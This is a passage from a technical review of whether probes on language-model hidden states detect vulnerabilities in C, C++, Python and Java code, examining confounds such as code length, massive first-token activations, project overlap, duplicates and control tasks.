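Stronger models have the same problem. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models through their APIs and 61 open ones on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable C and C++ functions and their fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same verdict in about 80% of the pairs and got both right in 18%. Across the 68 models, the verdict depended mainly on the text that the two versions share.

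A probe that has to give a yes or no also produces many ties. Lbath and Amini applied a threshold to their probe's scores on 435 test pairs from PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities. On three open models, the probe labelled 59 to 60% of the functions correctly, and its outcome rates imply that it gave both versions of a function the same label in about 75 to 77% of the pairs. That is within the range Wiryadi found for written verdicts. Ties this frequent are therefore partly a result of forcing a score into two categories. Even with yes-or-no labels, the probe was 7.4 to 8.7 points more accurate than the same models' direct verdicts on the same prompts, which were close to chance.

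### A stronger claim, from nine weaknesses

A year before Wiryadi's study, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) claimed in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* that language models encode "precise internal representations" that distinguish vulnerable from secure code. They used the same SVEN dataset as Wiryadi but included all nine of its weakness types. Four are the Python types that Wiryadi used. The other five occur mainly in C and concern memory and arithmetic, such as reading past the end of a buffer (CWE-125) or dereferencing a null pointer (CWE-476).

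Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type, on the hidden state at the last token, with 50 to 150 training examples per probe. They split the functions at random, so the same project could appear in training and in testing. For most of the probes, the text that the model read before the function also included four labelled examples from the dataset. Average accuracy over the nine types was as follows:

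| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Linear probe, code only | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Linear probe, with examples in the prompt | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Nonlinear probe, with examples in the prompt | 72% | 77% | 80% |

The 14B model's 40% score is misleading because about 27% of its answers were unusable and seem to have been counted as errors. About 55% of the usable answers were right. The prompt otherwise helped the model by describing the weakness to look for and including the labelled examples.

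The nonlinear probes did no better overall than the linear ones, which suggests that whatever the probes detect is represented roughly linearly. The gain from examples in the prompt is harder to interpret, because the examples could help the model process the function in a way that brings out the flaw, or only cue it to the dataset's typical repairs.

The accuracies for single weaknesses come from very few functions. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.1, and all the F1 scores match what a test set of five vulnerable and five secure functions would produce. For SQL injection in the 14B model, the probe apparently labelled all ten functions correctly. A score of nine out of ten would have a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 98%. The labels on the paper's two tables of these results also contradict its main results. The averages in the table for probes on compressed hidden states match the main results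 for uncompressed ones, and vice versa.

In both tables, probes are more accurate on the Python types than on the C types. With the 7B and 14B models, accuracy averages 88 to 93% on the four Python types and 66 to 74% on the five C types. The 14B probe reached only 60% on CWE-125 and CWE-476. "Precise" might describe the representation of SQL injection if a larger test confirmed the result, but it doesn't describe the representations of those two types.

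Asking a model directly whether code is vulnerable sometimes works. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with prompts only, and it recognised 99% of the vulnerable SQL functions and 68% of the secure ones, or about 84% on average. On several of the C weaknesses, however, it labelled almost every function secure.

### Letting the probes decide when to steer

Yu and colleagues then used their probes as switches for steering. As the model writes each token, every probe j classifies the current hidden state s. If probe j finds weakness j, the method adds a correction Δⱼ:

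s ← s + α(t)Δⱼ

If no probe responds, s doesn't change, and if several respond, their corrections add up. The factor α(t) shrinks exponentially with the number t of tokens written so far, so that the corrections don't accumulate over a long program. Δⱼ can be the mean-difference direction for that weakness, the direction perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary (with or without first compressing the states), or the output of a small network.

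With the perpendicular direction in the 7B model, the results were:

| Setting | Programs that CodeQL considers secure | HumanEval tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Correction at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Correction only when a probe responds | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| The same, without the shrinking factor | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The switch appears to help with both security and function. But Yu and colleagues trained the probes on the ends of complete functions, and the switch uses them on unfinished code, where a query the model is about to write isn't yet safe or vulnerable. The paper doesn't measure how often the probes are right on unfinished code. A switch that responds equally often but at random tokens would show whether the probes' classifications matter or the model simply benefits from being disturbed less often.

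The best correction for the 7B model came from the small network and raised the secure share by 8.9 points. In the 3B and 14B models, no correction gained more than about 1 point. When Yu and colleagues subtracted the perpendicular directions to make the 7B model's code less secure, the secure share instead rose to 80.4%. They suggest that the nine corrections may partly cancel when added together. That may explain the result, but if a push in either direction makes CodeQL rate the code as safer, some of the improvement may have little to do with security.

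### Compressed models and Java bugs

*LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to decide how many layers can be cut from a model. The probes are small nonlinear networks that predict how complex a piece of code is, measured, for example, by the number of separate paths through it. Wiryadi cites the paper as earlier work that applied linear probes to vulnerability classification in compressed models, but its probes are not linear and do not classify vulnerabilities. BERT and Gemma 2B do the classification, with scores of up to 86.9%, after further training on labelled C and C++ code. This training changes the hidden states, so the scores show what the models can learn about vulnerabilities, not what they represented beforehand.

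In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used existing sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, without changing the language models. They selected the features whose activation differed most between buggy and repaired Java functions, and trained random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) on them. The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on a set of artificial bugs. They report that the random forests beat classifiers based on word frequencies, as well as GraphCodeBERT and ModernBERT, two smaller models they had fine-tuned for the task.

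The result is weak evidence about security because these datasets contain ordinary bugs. In one of the paper's examples, the code wrongly adds a slash to a database address. The F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bugs found, also have a high baseline. On balanced data, a classifier that calls every function buggy gets 0.67, the same as the result on the artificial bugs. GitBug-Java provided only 90 bugs, so its test set, a random fifth of the functions, has 36 items.

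Another weakness is that the selection rule averages the absolute size of each feature's change between the two versions, so a feature that rises in half of the repairs and falls in the other half scores as highly as one that always falls. Melo, Mamede and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns, since sparse autoencoders can produce features that look interpretable even from models with random weights.

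### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between Yu and colleagues and Wiryadi disappears when the tests are similar. Both measured accuracy on SVEN functions with the two larger Qwen models in Yu's table. Without examples in the prompt, Yu's probes reached 68% and 75% on all nine vulnerability types, and Wiryadi's reached 76% and 74% on the four Python types. Yu's probes did better on the Python types alone, at 88% to 93%. Those results came from one probe per type, with labelled examples in the prompt and possible project overlap, any of which could explain the difference. Luck could also account for part of it, because the test had only about 40 Python functions.

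Moving to new weakness types lowers performance more, at least for the Qwen models, whose pair-ranking rate fell by about 10 points, as described above. Project overlap may matter less than researchers fear. When Lbath and Amini kept projects apart in cross-validation, accuracy dropped by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. It dropped by about 6 points when they moved from cross-validation to PrimeVul's test set, which contains newer code.

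The role of the programming language is unclear. Wiryadi's preliminary runs on weakness types found mainly in C and C++ scored at chance, and Yu's results on C were weak. Yet Cichoń and Dmitruk found pair-ranking rates of 81 to 82% for linear probes on C and C++ in six open models, with no project shared between training and testing. So C code itself can't be the obstacle. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not hold out weakness types, and they had many more C examples than Yu, who had 50 to 150 per type.

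Their 81% is also consistent with the 60% accuracy that Lbath and Amini report on similar code, because ranking two versions of a function doesn't require a single threshold that works for all functions. Later work on C by Melo and colleagues focuses mainly on this difference between paired and absolute signals.

### What a win over the model's answer means

The probe has an advantage over the prompt in these comparisons, so its better results may not mean that the model represents the flaw but fails to report it. Researchers fit thousands of weights to labelled functions, which teaches the probe what this dataset counts as vulnerable. The prompted model has to work this out from a question and at most a few examples. Answering "yes" for both the vulnerable function and its fix may even be correct, because the fix removes one flaw and the function can contain others.

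Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested an activation oracle, an add-on that lets a language model answer questions in words about hidden states inserted into it. The oracle wasn't trained on the vulnerability labels. Its pair-ranking rate was 43 to 52%, compared with 45 to 55% for the yes/no probabilities and 81 to 82% for the trained probes. This suggests that training on the labels, rather than access to the hidden states alone, made much of the difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the oracle received only the last fifty tokens of each function, at one layer, and could have missed the flaw.

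A fairer comparison between the probe and the model's answer would also use the training labels to choose the sign and threshold of the model's yes/no score. That alone would have changed the result for DeepSeek-Coder. Researchers could also train another classifier on the same labels without using the language model, as Cichoń and Dmitruk did with word frequencies. On pairs of matched length, the word-frequency classifier ranked 64% correctly and the probe 78%.

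The probe's 14-point lead over the word-frequency classifier is better evidence that the model contributes something than its lead over the prompt, because the probe and the word-frequency classifier learned from the same labels. The model could still be contributing something simpler than a representation of security. Hidden states reflect the order and context of words, which word frequencies ignore, so a probe could learn to recognise a newly added bounds check without any information about whether the check was needed. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the probe's signal follows the code that a patch adds. Lbath and Amini argue that their probe detects the vulnerability itself, because it rarely labels the vulnerable version safe and the repaired version vulnerable. That rules out features that both versions share, but a probe that detected only a check added by the repair would also rarely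 reverse the labels.

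## Is vulnerability encoded in a single program or only in a comparison of two versions?

Melo and colleagues found a direction in language-model hidden states for C code that ranks the vulnerable version of a function above its fix in 87 to 88% of pairs. Their probes did only moderately better than guessing when judging one function at a time. They conclude that vulnerability is more accessible as a "paired relational signal" (this version is riskier than that one) than as a label on a single program. But the same results would appear if each program carried a weak signal of its own, hidden by the large differences between programs. Part of the 87% may also come from signs that the code was edited, or from the change in its length.

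### Eight models and three sets of C code

The eight open models have 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen2.5, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder families. The main data are the 1,618 pairs of C code from DeltaSecommits, a collection of real security fixes. Melo and colleagues repeated the pair-ordering measurement on 423 pairs from SVEN and 4,101 from PreciseBugs. They used only C code so that a probe could not rely on differences between programming languages.

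In cross-validation, Melo and colleagues always kept the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function on the same side of the split. Separating them would probably lower a probe's score, although leaks between training and test data usually inflate it. The two versions have nearly identical hidden states, so a probe trained on one will tend to give the other the same label, which is wrong. Keeping pairs together appears to have raised the AUROC by 0.055 for probes on the last token's state and by 0.016 for probes on the average over all tokens. Melo and colleagues describe no similar rule for projects, so code from one project could appear in both training and test data, which Wiryadi's splits prevented.

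### Weakness type is easier to read than vulnerability

One set of probes was given only vulnerable code and classified it by weakness type, choosing between two types at a time. Injection flaws, path traversal and memory errors were easy to distinguish from one another. Closely related memory errors were harder to distinguish, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. Model size made little difference. The average was 0.914 for the models with about 7 billion parameters and 0.908 for those with 13 to 15 billion.

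Another set of probes used the same kind of averaged hidden state to distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones, and the best AUROC was 0.648. Averaging over tokens contributed 0.117 of that, which implies an AUROC of about 0.53 for the last token's state alone.

| What the method had to tell apart | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One weakness type from another | Median AUROC | 0.877 |
| Vulnerable functions from fixed ones | Best AUROC | 0.648 |
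| A vulnerable function from its own fix | Pair-ranking rate | 87–88% |

Melo and colleagues call the result for weakness types "functional encoding", meaning that the hidden states reflect what the code does. The name is fair, since these probes may detect nothing more. Running them on the fixed versions would be a simple check. If a probe still labelled a repaired buffer copy "buffer overflow", it would have learned what the code does rather than whether it is vulnerable.

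The low figure for vulnerability may be due to inaccurate labels and missing context rather than to the models. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite Croft and colleagues (2023), who found 20 to 71% of the labels inaccurate in datasets built from security fixes. They also cite Risse and colleagues (2025), who inspected functions by hand and found many that are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Suppose a function copies a string without checking its length, but every caller checks the length first. Whether an attacker can exploit the function depends on its callers, so a probe that is given only the function's text can't do well on such cases. Missing context is less of a problem when comparing two versions, because a correctly added check makes the function at least as safe as before, whatever code calls it.

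### One direction for most pairs

Melo and colleagues computed the direction d at each layer as the mean difference, vulnerable minus fixed, between the hidden states of the training pairs, with each function's hidden states averaged over all its tokens. A test pair counts as correctly ordered if the vulnerable version projects further along d than the fixed version.

The paper reports results for every fourth layer from layer 3 to layer 27. From layer 3 to layer 23, the direction ordered 87 to 88% of the pairs correctly. It hardly changed across these layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.988 to 0.996 between any two of them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. At layer 27, the share of pairs ordered correctly fell to 70%, and the direction had almost nothing in common with the earlier ones. The results for SVEN were nearly the same, with a peak of 86 to 87%. In each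 of the paper's three groups of models, the share ordered correctly averaged 83 to 86% over layers 3 to 23.

The direction also transferred between families of weaknesses. A direction computed only from memory-safety fixes correctly ordered 83.9% of the information-disclosure pairs and 80.0% of the resource-leak pairs. Transfer was weaker for injection flaws, at 70 to 75%. A typical fix for an overflow adds a bounds check, while a fix for a leak releases memory or closes a file. A direction that detected only bounds checks should have done poorly on leaks, so this one must reflect something that many kinds of repair share. That could be reduced danger, but it could also be a side effect of editing, since most edits change the length of the code.

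### How 87% and 0.65 can both be true

An invented example with normal distributions shows how a signal can order pairs well and still fail on single functions. Give every function a score along the direction, in units of the average shift that a flaw causes. Vulnerable versions then score 1 higher than their fixes on average. If this difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.89, the share of pairs in the right order is

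Φ(1 / 0.89) ≈ 0.87

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Now suppose that the scores within each group, vulnerable or fixed, have a standard deviation of 1.9, because functions differ in subject, style and size. For a vulnerable function and the fixed version of some other function, the score difference still averages 1, but its standard deviation is 1.9 × √2, or about 2.69. So

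AUROC = Φ(1 / 2.69) ≈ 0.65

Even the best threshold would label only about 60% of the functions correctly. These two standard deviations reproduce the published figures, but nobody has measured them in the models.

A bathroom scale works the same way. Two readings an hour apart can show that someone drank a litre of water in between, but a single reading doesn't show whether they drank anything, even though the scale has no special "relational" way of registering the water.

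Each model reads one version of a function at a time, and the researchers subtract the hidden states afterwards. Whatever raises or lowers a function's score is therefore already in that function's own hidden state before the comparison. The signal is "relational" in the sense that it becomes readable through comparison, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a model represents "A is riskier than B" without representing anything about A.

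Melo and colleagues tested whether a more flexible classifier could find the missing label. A small neural network with 64 hidden units reached an AUROC of 0.635 to 0.644, no better than the linear probe, which makes a simple curved boundary unlikely. They leave open whether larger networks, or methods applied to individual tokens, would do better.

Preprocessing may also have removed part of the signal before the linear probes were trained. Melo and colleagues rescaled every entry of the hidden states to the same spread, then kept only 50 principal components, the combinations of entries that vary most across the data. These held 61.3% of the variation. The largest variation probably comes from differences between programs, so the discarded part could include some of the small change that a fix makes. Keeping 100 components changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, which makes a large loss less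 likely but doesn't rule one out.

They computed the pair ordering on raw hidden states, without either step, so the 87% and the 0.648 come from differently processed data as well as different tasks. An AUROC for the raw scores along d would have made the comparison cleaner.

### Before and after an edit

Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction in code review, where a tool could compare the code before and after a proposed change and flag changes that move it towards the vulnerable side. This would work only if the direction tracks vulnerability rather than age, and in every pair in their data the vulnerable version is also the older one. The dataset card, *DeltaSecommits* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026), lists the two fields as `prior_version` and `after_version`.

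Agreement among the three datasets doesn't help with this problem. The PreciseBugs pairs come from repairs in open-source projects. Melo and colleagues describe SVEN as synthetic, but according to Wiryadi it too consists of functions before and after a fix.

A later version of a function may have more conditions, more comments or calls to newer helper functions, whatever the reason for the edit. Language models react to such differences outside security. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared buggy code with its repair, scoring both by the probabilities a model gives to their tokens. Scores based on the lowest and the highest token probability consistently favoured the repaired code, whether or not the model's training data had contained either version. These output probabilities provide little evidence about directions in hidden states, but they make a general "after a repair" signal plausible.

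Melo and colleagues concede that their direction may capture "general code-change signals". They propose comparing it with refactoring, in which programmers reorganise code without changing what it does. If the direction also put the older version on the vulnerable side in about 87% of refactoring pairs, its success on security fixes would not be evidence that it represents security. A rate near 50% would rule out a general edit signal, but researchers would still have to test ordinary bug fixes, because the direction might represent repairs of any kind. At 70%, the direction would partly reflect general edits and partly reflect security. The refactorings would also need to change the length of the code in the same way as security fixes do, because otherwise a low rate might only mean that refactoring adds less code.

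They did not run this test because they lacked data. The one comparable dataset they cite is for C++ and has 16 examples. If the direction ordered 12 of these 16 in the same way, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 51% to 90%, a range that includes both near-chance and highly consistent ordering.

Commits that introduced a vulnerability would better distinguish a direction for danger from a direction for "before an edit". In these commits the older version is the safe one, so the danger direction would score the newer version higher, while the "before an edit" direction would score the older version higher. These are also the changes that a reviewer most needs to catch.

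### A length effect from the first token

Length could also explain these results. This explanation is an inference from several separate findings, and nobody has yet tested it on this direction.

In many language models, a few entries of the hidden states are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured a largest entry of about 2,600 in Llama 2 7B, where the median entry is 0.2. These massive activations always occupy the same few positions in the vector. They occur at the first token and, in some models, at a few others such as the first full stop or line break. Their values barely depend on the text's topic. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that the affected token's activations are hundreds or even thousands of times those of other tokens.

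Averaging over all tokens turns such a constant into a measure of length. If m is the first token's huge state and T is the number of tokens,

average state ≈ m/T + (average over the ordinary tokens)

If an entry is 2,500 at the first token and close to 0 everywhere else, its average over a function of 200 tokens is about 12.5. If a fix adds 10 tokens, the average falls to 11.9, a change of 0.6. In an ordinary entry, ten new tokens whose values differ from the rest by 0.4 would change the average by only about 0.02.

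The difference between the two versions, and therefore the mean difference d, then consists largely of m × (1/T vulnerable − 1/T fixed). Ordering the two versions in each pair along d would amount to ordering them by length. The training pairs set the sign of d, so it matters how consistently fixes change the length in one direction, but not whether they usually lengthen or shorten the code.

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found that the fixed version is longer than the vulnerable one in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. Among the 564 test pairs, the fix is longer in 475 and equally long in 25. A rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable and guesses at random on ties would order about 86% of these test pairs correctly. Length would be of little use for deciding whether a single function is vulnerable or fixed, since functions range from a few lines to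 thousands of tokens. Length alone can therefore produce a high pair-ranking rate and an AUROC near 0.5 on single functions.

Melo and colleagues report that vulnerable code in DeltaSecommits is 20% longer on average, but the fixed version could still be longer in most pairs. Suppose nine functions grow from 100 to 105 tokens when fixed, and a tenth shrinks from 2,000 to 1,500. The vulnerable versions are then 19% longer on average, although the fix is longer in nine pairs out of ten. The average of 1/T depends mostly on short functions, so those nine pairs would determine the sign of d. The paper doesn't report the share of pairs in which each version is longer, but anyone with the dataset could count it.

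### Does the pattern across layers fit?

The direction's unusual stability makes this explanation worth taking seriously. At layer 3 the model has done little work on the code, and one would expect a judgement about security to develop over the next twenty layers. A constant that enters early and stays in the residual stream would instead give a nearly unchanging direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through several models and found that they appear abruptly, remain steady and vanish near the end. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 3 and 4 (counting from 0) add them, and layers 26 and 27 cancel them. The direction also disappears at layer 27, the model's last layer.

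The probe results are also consistent with a direction that consisted mainly of a few entries with huge raw values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled AUROC on the rescaled states falls only slightly, from 0.623 at layer 23 to 0.604 at layer 27, the last layer, while the direction in the raw states disappears. If those few entries did make up most of the direction, the 70% that remains at layer 27 might be a better estimate of the ordinary signal, although it could still include effects of length or editing.

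Other models could refute the explanation that massive activations cause the drop at layer 27. Llama 2 7B, from which Meta developed CodeLlama-7B, has 32 layers and cancels its massive activations at layer 30. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and starts to cancel them at layer 44. In both, the direction should still be intact at layer 27. Yet Melo and colleagues report that the alignment profiles of three of their models agree within 2 percentage points. If CodeLlama-7B also shows a drop at layer 27, massive activations can't be the cause in that model.

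Weak evidence also suggests that a detector can tell a vulnerable function from its fix by more than length. Bian and colleagues designed a detector to depend less on length, and it ranked 59.4% of the PrimeVul test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. So even if length explains much of the 87%, a real difference between the versions may remain. It is unknown how much of that difference Melo's direction captures.

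It is also unclear why Melo's direction correctly ordered 86 to 87% of the C pairs from SVEN when Wiryadi's preliminary C and C++ probes scored at chance. Wiryadi names language, sample size and weakness type as possible reasons for the chance result. Some of the gap could also come from a length effect in raw averages or from the different methods of training and scoring.

### What the length control covered

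Melo and colleagues describe controlling for length by fitting a regression that predicts the hidden states from the number of tokens, separately for vulnerable and fixed code, and recomputing the direction from the residuals. For the probe that judges single functions, they report that the best AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models after they removed the effect of the logarithm of the character count. They do not report a pair-ranking rate after a length control.

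The probe's result can't substitute for the missing result. Length does little to distinguish a vulnerable function from the fix of a different function, so removing length could hardly have changed the AUROC. The probe also works on rescaled entries, so the massive activations have no more weight in it than any other entry.

The regression might not remove the effect from the pair ordering either. In the example above, the average of the large entry falls by 25 when a function grows from 50 to 100 tokens, but by only about 0.12 when it grows from 1,000 to 1,050. A linear regression on token count can't fit that curve. If the researchers subtracted each group's complete prediction, including its constant term, the remaining states of both groups would also average zero on the training data, leaving no mean difference from which to compute a direction.

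Leaving the first token and any others with massive activations out of the average would directly test the first-token explanation, which would be wrong if the direction still ordered 87% of pairs. Length could also act through the ordinary tokens, and the padding experiment of Bian and colleagues is a good model for testing this. They inserted neutral comments into vulnerable functions until the functions were as long as their fixed versions. In one example, the comments contained no words and left the flaw in place, but the padding alone pushed the vulnerability score of CodeBERT, a small model they had trained as a detector, above its alarm threshold.

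## How can a security signal be told apart from surface clues?

The clearest way to tell a security signal apart from a surface clue is a crossed design, in which the clue and the security of the code vary independently. Most published controls are weaker. They remove one clue at a time or estimate how well a classifier could do without any information about security.

### Clues that can pass for security

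| Clue | How it can pass for security | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Words in prompts and comments | "Insecure" appears only above vulnerable code | Delete comments and use one prompt for both versions |
| Function and variable names | Only the fixed versions have names like `safe_query` | Replace names with neutral or random ones |
| API tokens | A placeholder or a checking function appears only in fixed code | Add safe code without the token and vulnerable code with it |
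| Length | Repairs usually add lines | Pad the shorter version, or compare versions of equal length |
| Project style | One project supplies most of the vulnerable code | Keep each project on one side of the split |
| Duplicates | A test function also appears in the training data | Remove exact and near copies before splitting |

Several of these clues have turned up in widely used data. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, removed duplicates from the VulDeePecker dataset of C and C++ samples before training detectors on it. They also replaced words that gave the label away, such as "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found artifacts in the same data that occur in only one class, such as certain buffer sizes, so a detector could classify programs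 by the size in a buffer's declaration. The study concludes that the VulDeePecker detector does rely on combinations of such artifacts.

When the model writes the code, prompt wording needs its own control, because the Phi-1.5 prompts encouraged copying of placeholders. Yan and Yao remove this clue by comparing pairs that share the same prompt. Length could explain the 87% pair-ordering result on C code, and this could be tested with padding like that used by Bian and colleagues.

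Project style affects how well results carry over to other projects. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) reports that the study behind DiverseVul, another C and C++ dataset, found generalising to unseen projects a significant challenge. Wiryadi's split by project prevents a probe from using project style to raise its score.

Duplicates can inflate a classifier's accuracy. If 30% of the test functions have a copy in the training data, a classifier that only memorises gets those right and guesses on the others, so its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 227 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025 in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*. They list high duplication rates, inaccurate labels and a narrow range of security weaknesses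 among the datasets' known faults. They also note that researchers often use their own datasets, metrics and splits, which makes it hard to tell whether a better score reflects a better detector.

Some of these controls can remove real evidence along with the surface clue. If a function passes a value through `escape_sql` and the body of `escape_sql` is in another file, the name is the only sign that the value is harmless. Once a researcher renames it to `f17`, the visible code no longer shows whether the function is secure. Renaming only local variables and the function under test is safer.

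### How vulnerability detectors failed

Detectors are models trained, usually by changing their weights, to label code as vulnerable or safe. A probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it learns from the same kind of labels and can take the same shortcuts.

Risse and Böhme tested six small language models, five of them from a public leaderboard, on a dataset called Devign. They applied changes that leave the program's behaviour as it was, then counted how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost:

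| Change to the test code | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Renaming the function or its parameters | About 1 or less |
| Reordering the parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Adding a call to an extra function that returns nothing | 1.8 to 18.1 |
| Pasting code from the training set in as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |

Making the same change to the training data as to the test data restored 69% of the lost accuracy on average. But when the two changes differed, the average loss grew from 2.5 points to 3.2. So the models had learned to ignore particular edits, which did not make them attend to security in general.

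A detector can be little affected by renaming and still be unable to tell a vulnerability from its repair. Risse and Böhme paired Devign's vulnerable functions with their fixed versions, which gave 13,100 pairs. The six models averaged 65.7% accuracy on the usual test data but 43.4% on the pairs, where giving both versions the same label would score 50%. After training on such pairs, they reached 59.8%.

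Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, found a much larger effect of names in chat models. They asked eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, about 228 pieces of code. Changing function or variable names led to wrong answers in up to 26% of cases, and adding library functions did so in up to 17%. The models were also biased towards security-related names, which caused them to overlook real flaws. This may explain part of the difference from Risse and Böhme, whose new parameter names were random and so removed clues without adding misleading ones such as `sanitize`. The figures describe the models as they were in October 2023, when Ullah and colleagues accessed them.

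Cleaner data also lowered scores. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reassessed seven models on PrimeVul, a dataset with better labels and a more realistic mix of code, and compared PrimeVul with the older BigVul dataset. One of its measures is the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when false alarms are limited to 0.5% of safe functions. The 2024 study of popular programming languages identifies low F1 scores as the main problem with the results on both PrimeVul and DiverseVul. PrimeVul also includes pairs of functions that share at least 80% of their code, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025), so the functions in a pair can differ little in subject or style.

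Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested five detectors more directly. They changed code in ways that either preserved or removed the feature responsible for the vulnerability. Predictions changed in only about 2% of cases when the feature was preserved, but the detectors still predicted a vulnerability in about 84% of cases when it was removed. The 2% figure alone is not evidence that the detectors recognize vulnerabilities, because a program that labels everything vulnerable would never change its predictions. A probe should likewise be tested for whether its score stays stable when someone reorders a function's parameters and changes when someone removes the flaw.

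The problem persists in more capable models. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's 2026 test, even Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave a vulnerable function and its fixed version the same verdict.

### Control tasks and random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a different worry, that a probe might memorise its answers instead of reading them from the hidden states. The paper's main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe must classify each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be tag 12. A probe can then succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

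Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, Hewitt and Liang found:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

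If every function in a code dataset gets its own random label, nothing in the training data helps with a new function, so the control probe scores about 50% however well it memorises. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this on an artificial task with two possible answers, where control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% after the labels were shuffled across sequences. Such a control is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how easily a probe could exploit a clue.

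A control task for code would need labels that carry over to new functions, as the random tags do for words. For example, all functions that call the same library could share a random label. If a probe learned those labels nearly as well as the security labels, it could be recognising libraries in both cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but destroys any other. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

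The same method could work for placeholders. Suppose that 80 of 100 functions with a placeholder are safe, but only 30 of 100 without one. Shuffling the labels within each group still lets a control probe learn to predict safety from the placeholder, which gives the right label for 80 + 70 = 150 of the 200 functions, or 75%. A real probe that reaches 85% must be using something besides the placeholder. But if all the functions with a placeholder are safe and all the others are vulnerable, shuffling within the groups changes no labels, so the control probe is the same as the real one. No reanalysis of that dataset can then separate the placeholder from security.

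This is why selectivity can't establish whether a probe is detecting security or a surface clue. A probe that detects question marks would do well on the security labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective without encoding anything about security. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity shows that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

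Researchers also disagree about whether control tasks measure memorisation properly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task although other results suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't help a probe predict random labels. The objection seems right, because hidden states contain the word's identity, which is what the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described using the hidden states. This avoids tuning the probe for selectivity, but a surface clue such as a question mark would also give a very compact description.

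### What word counts can achieve

A text-only baseline is trained on the same labels as the probe, but uses the code's text instead of the model's hidden states. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a standard classifier using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts |
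|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On BigVul and Devign, a detector's high score is therefore poor evidence that it has found any vulnerabilities. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that the best detectors may not use word counts. The low word-count score on DiverseVul doesn't rule out other surface clues in that dataset, such as word order and layout, which word counts miss.

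Risse and colleagues also inspected functions by hand. In all 151 that they confirmed as vulnerable, the vulnerability depended on code or conditions outside the function. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they could construct a context that made the function vulnerable. They conclude that high scores on such data must come from spurious correlations. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a missing check makes a vulnerability more likely even when the calling code determines whether there is one.

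For probes, the useful figure is the margin over such a baseline, like the 14 points that Cichoń and Dmitruk found.

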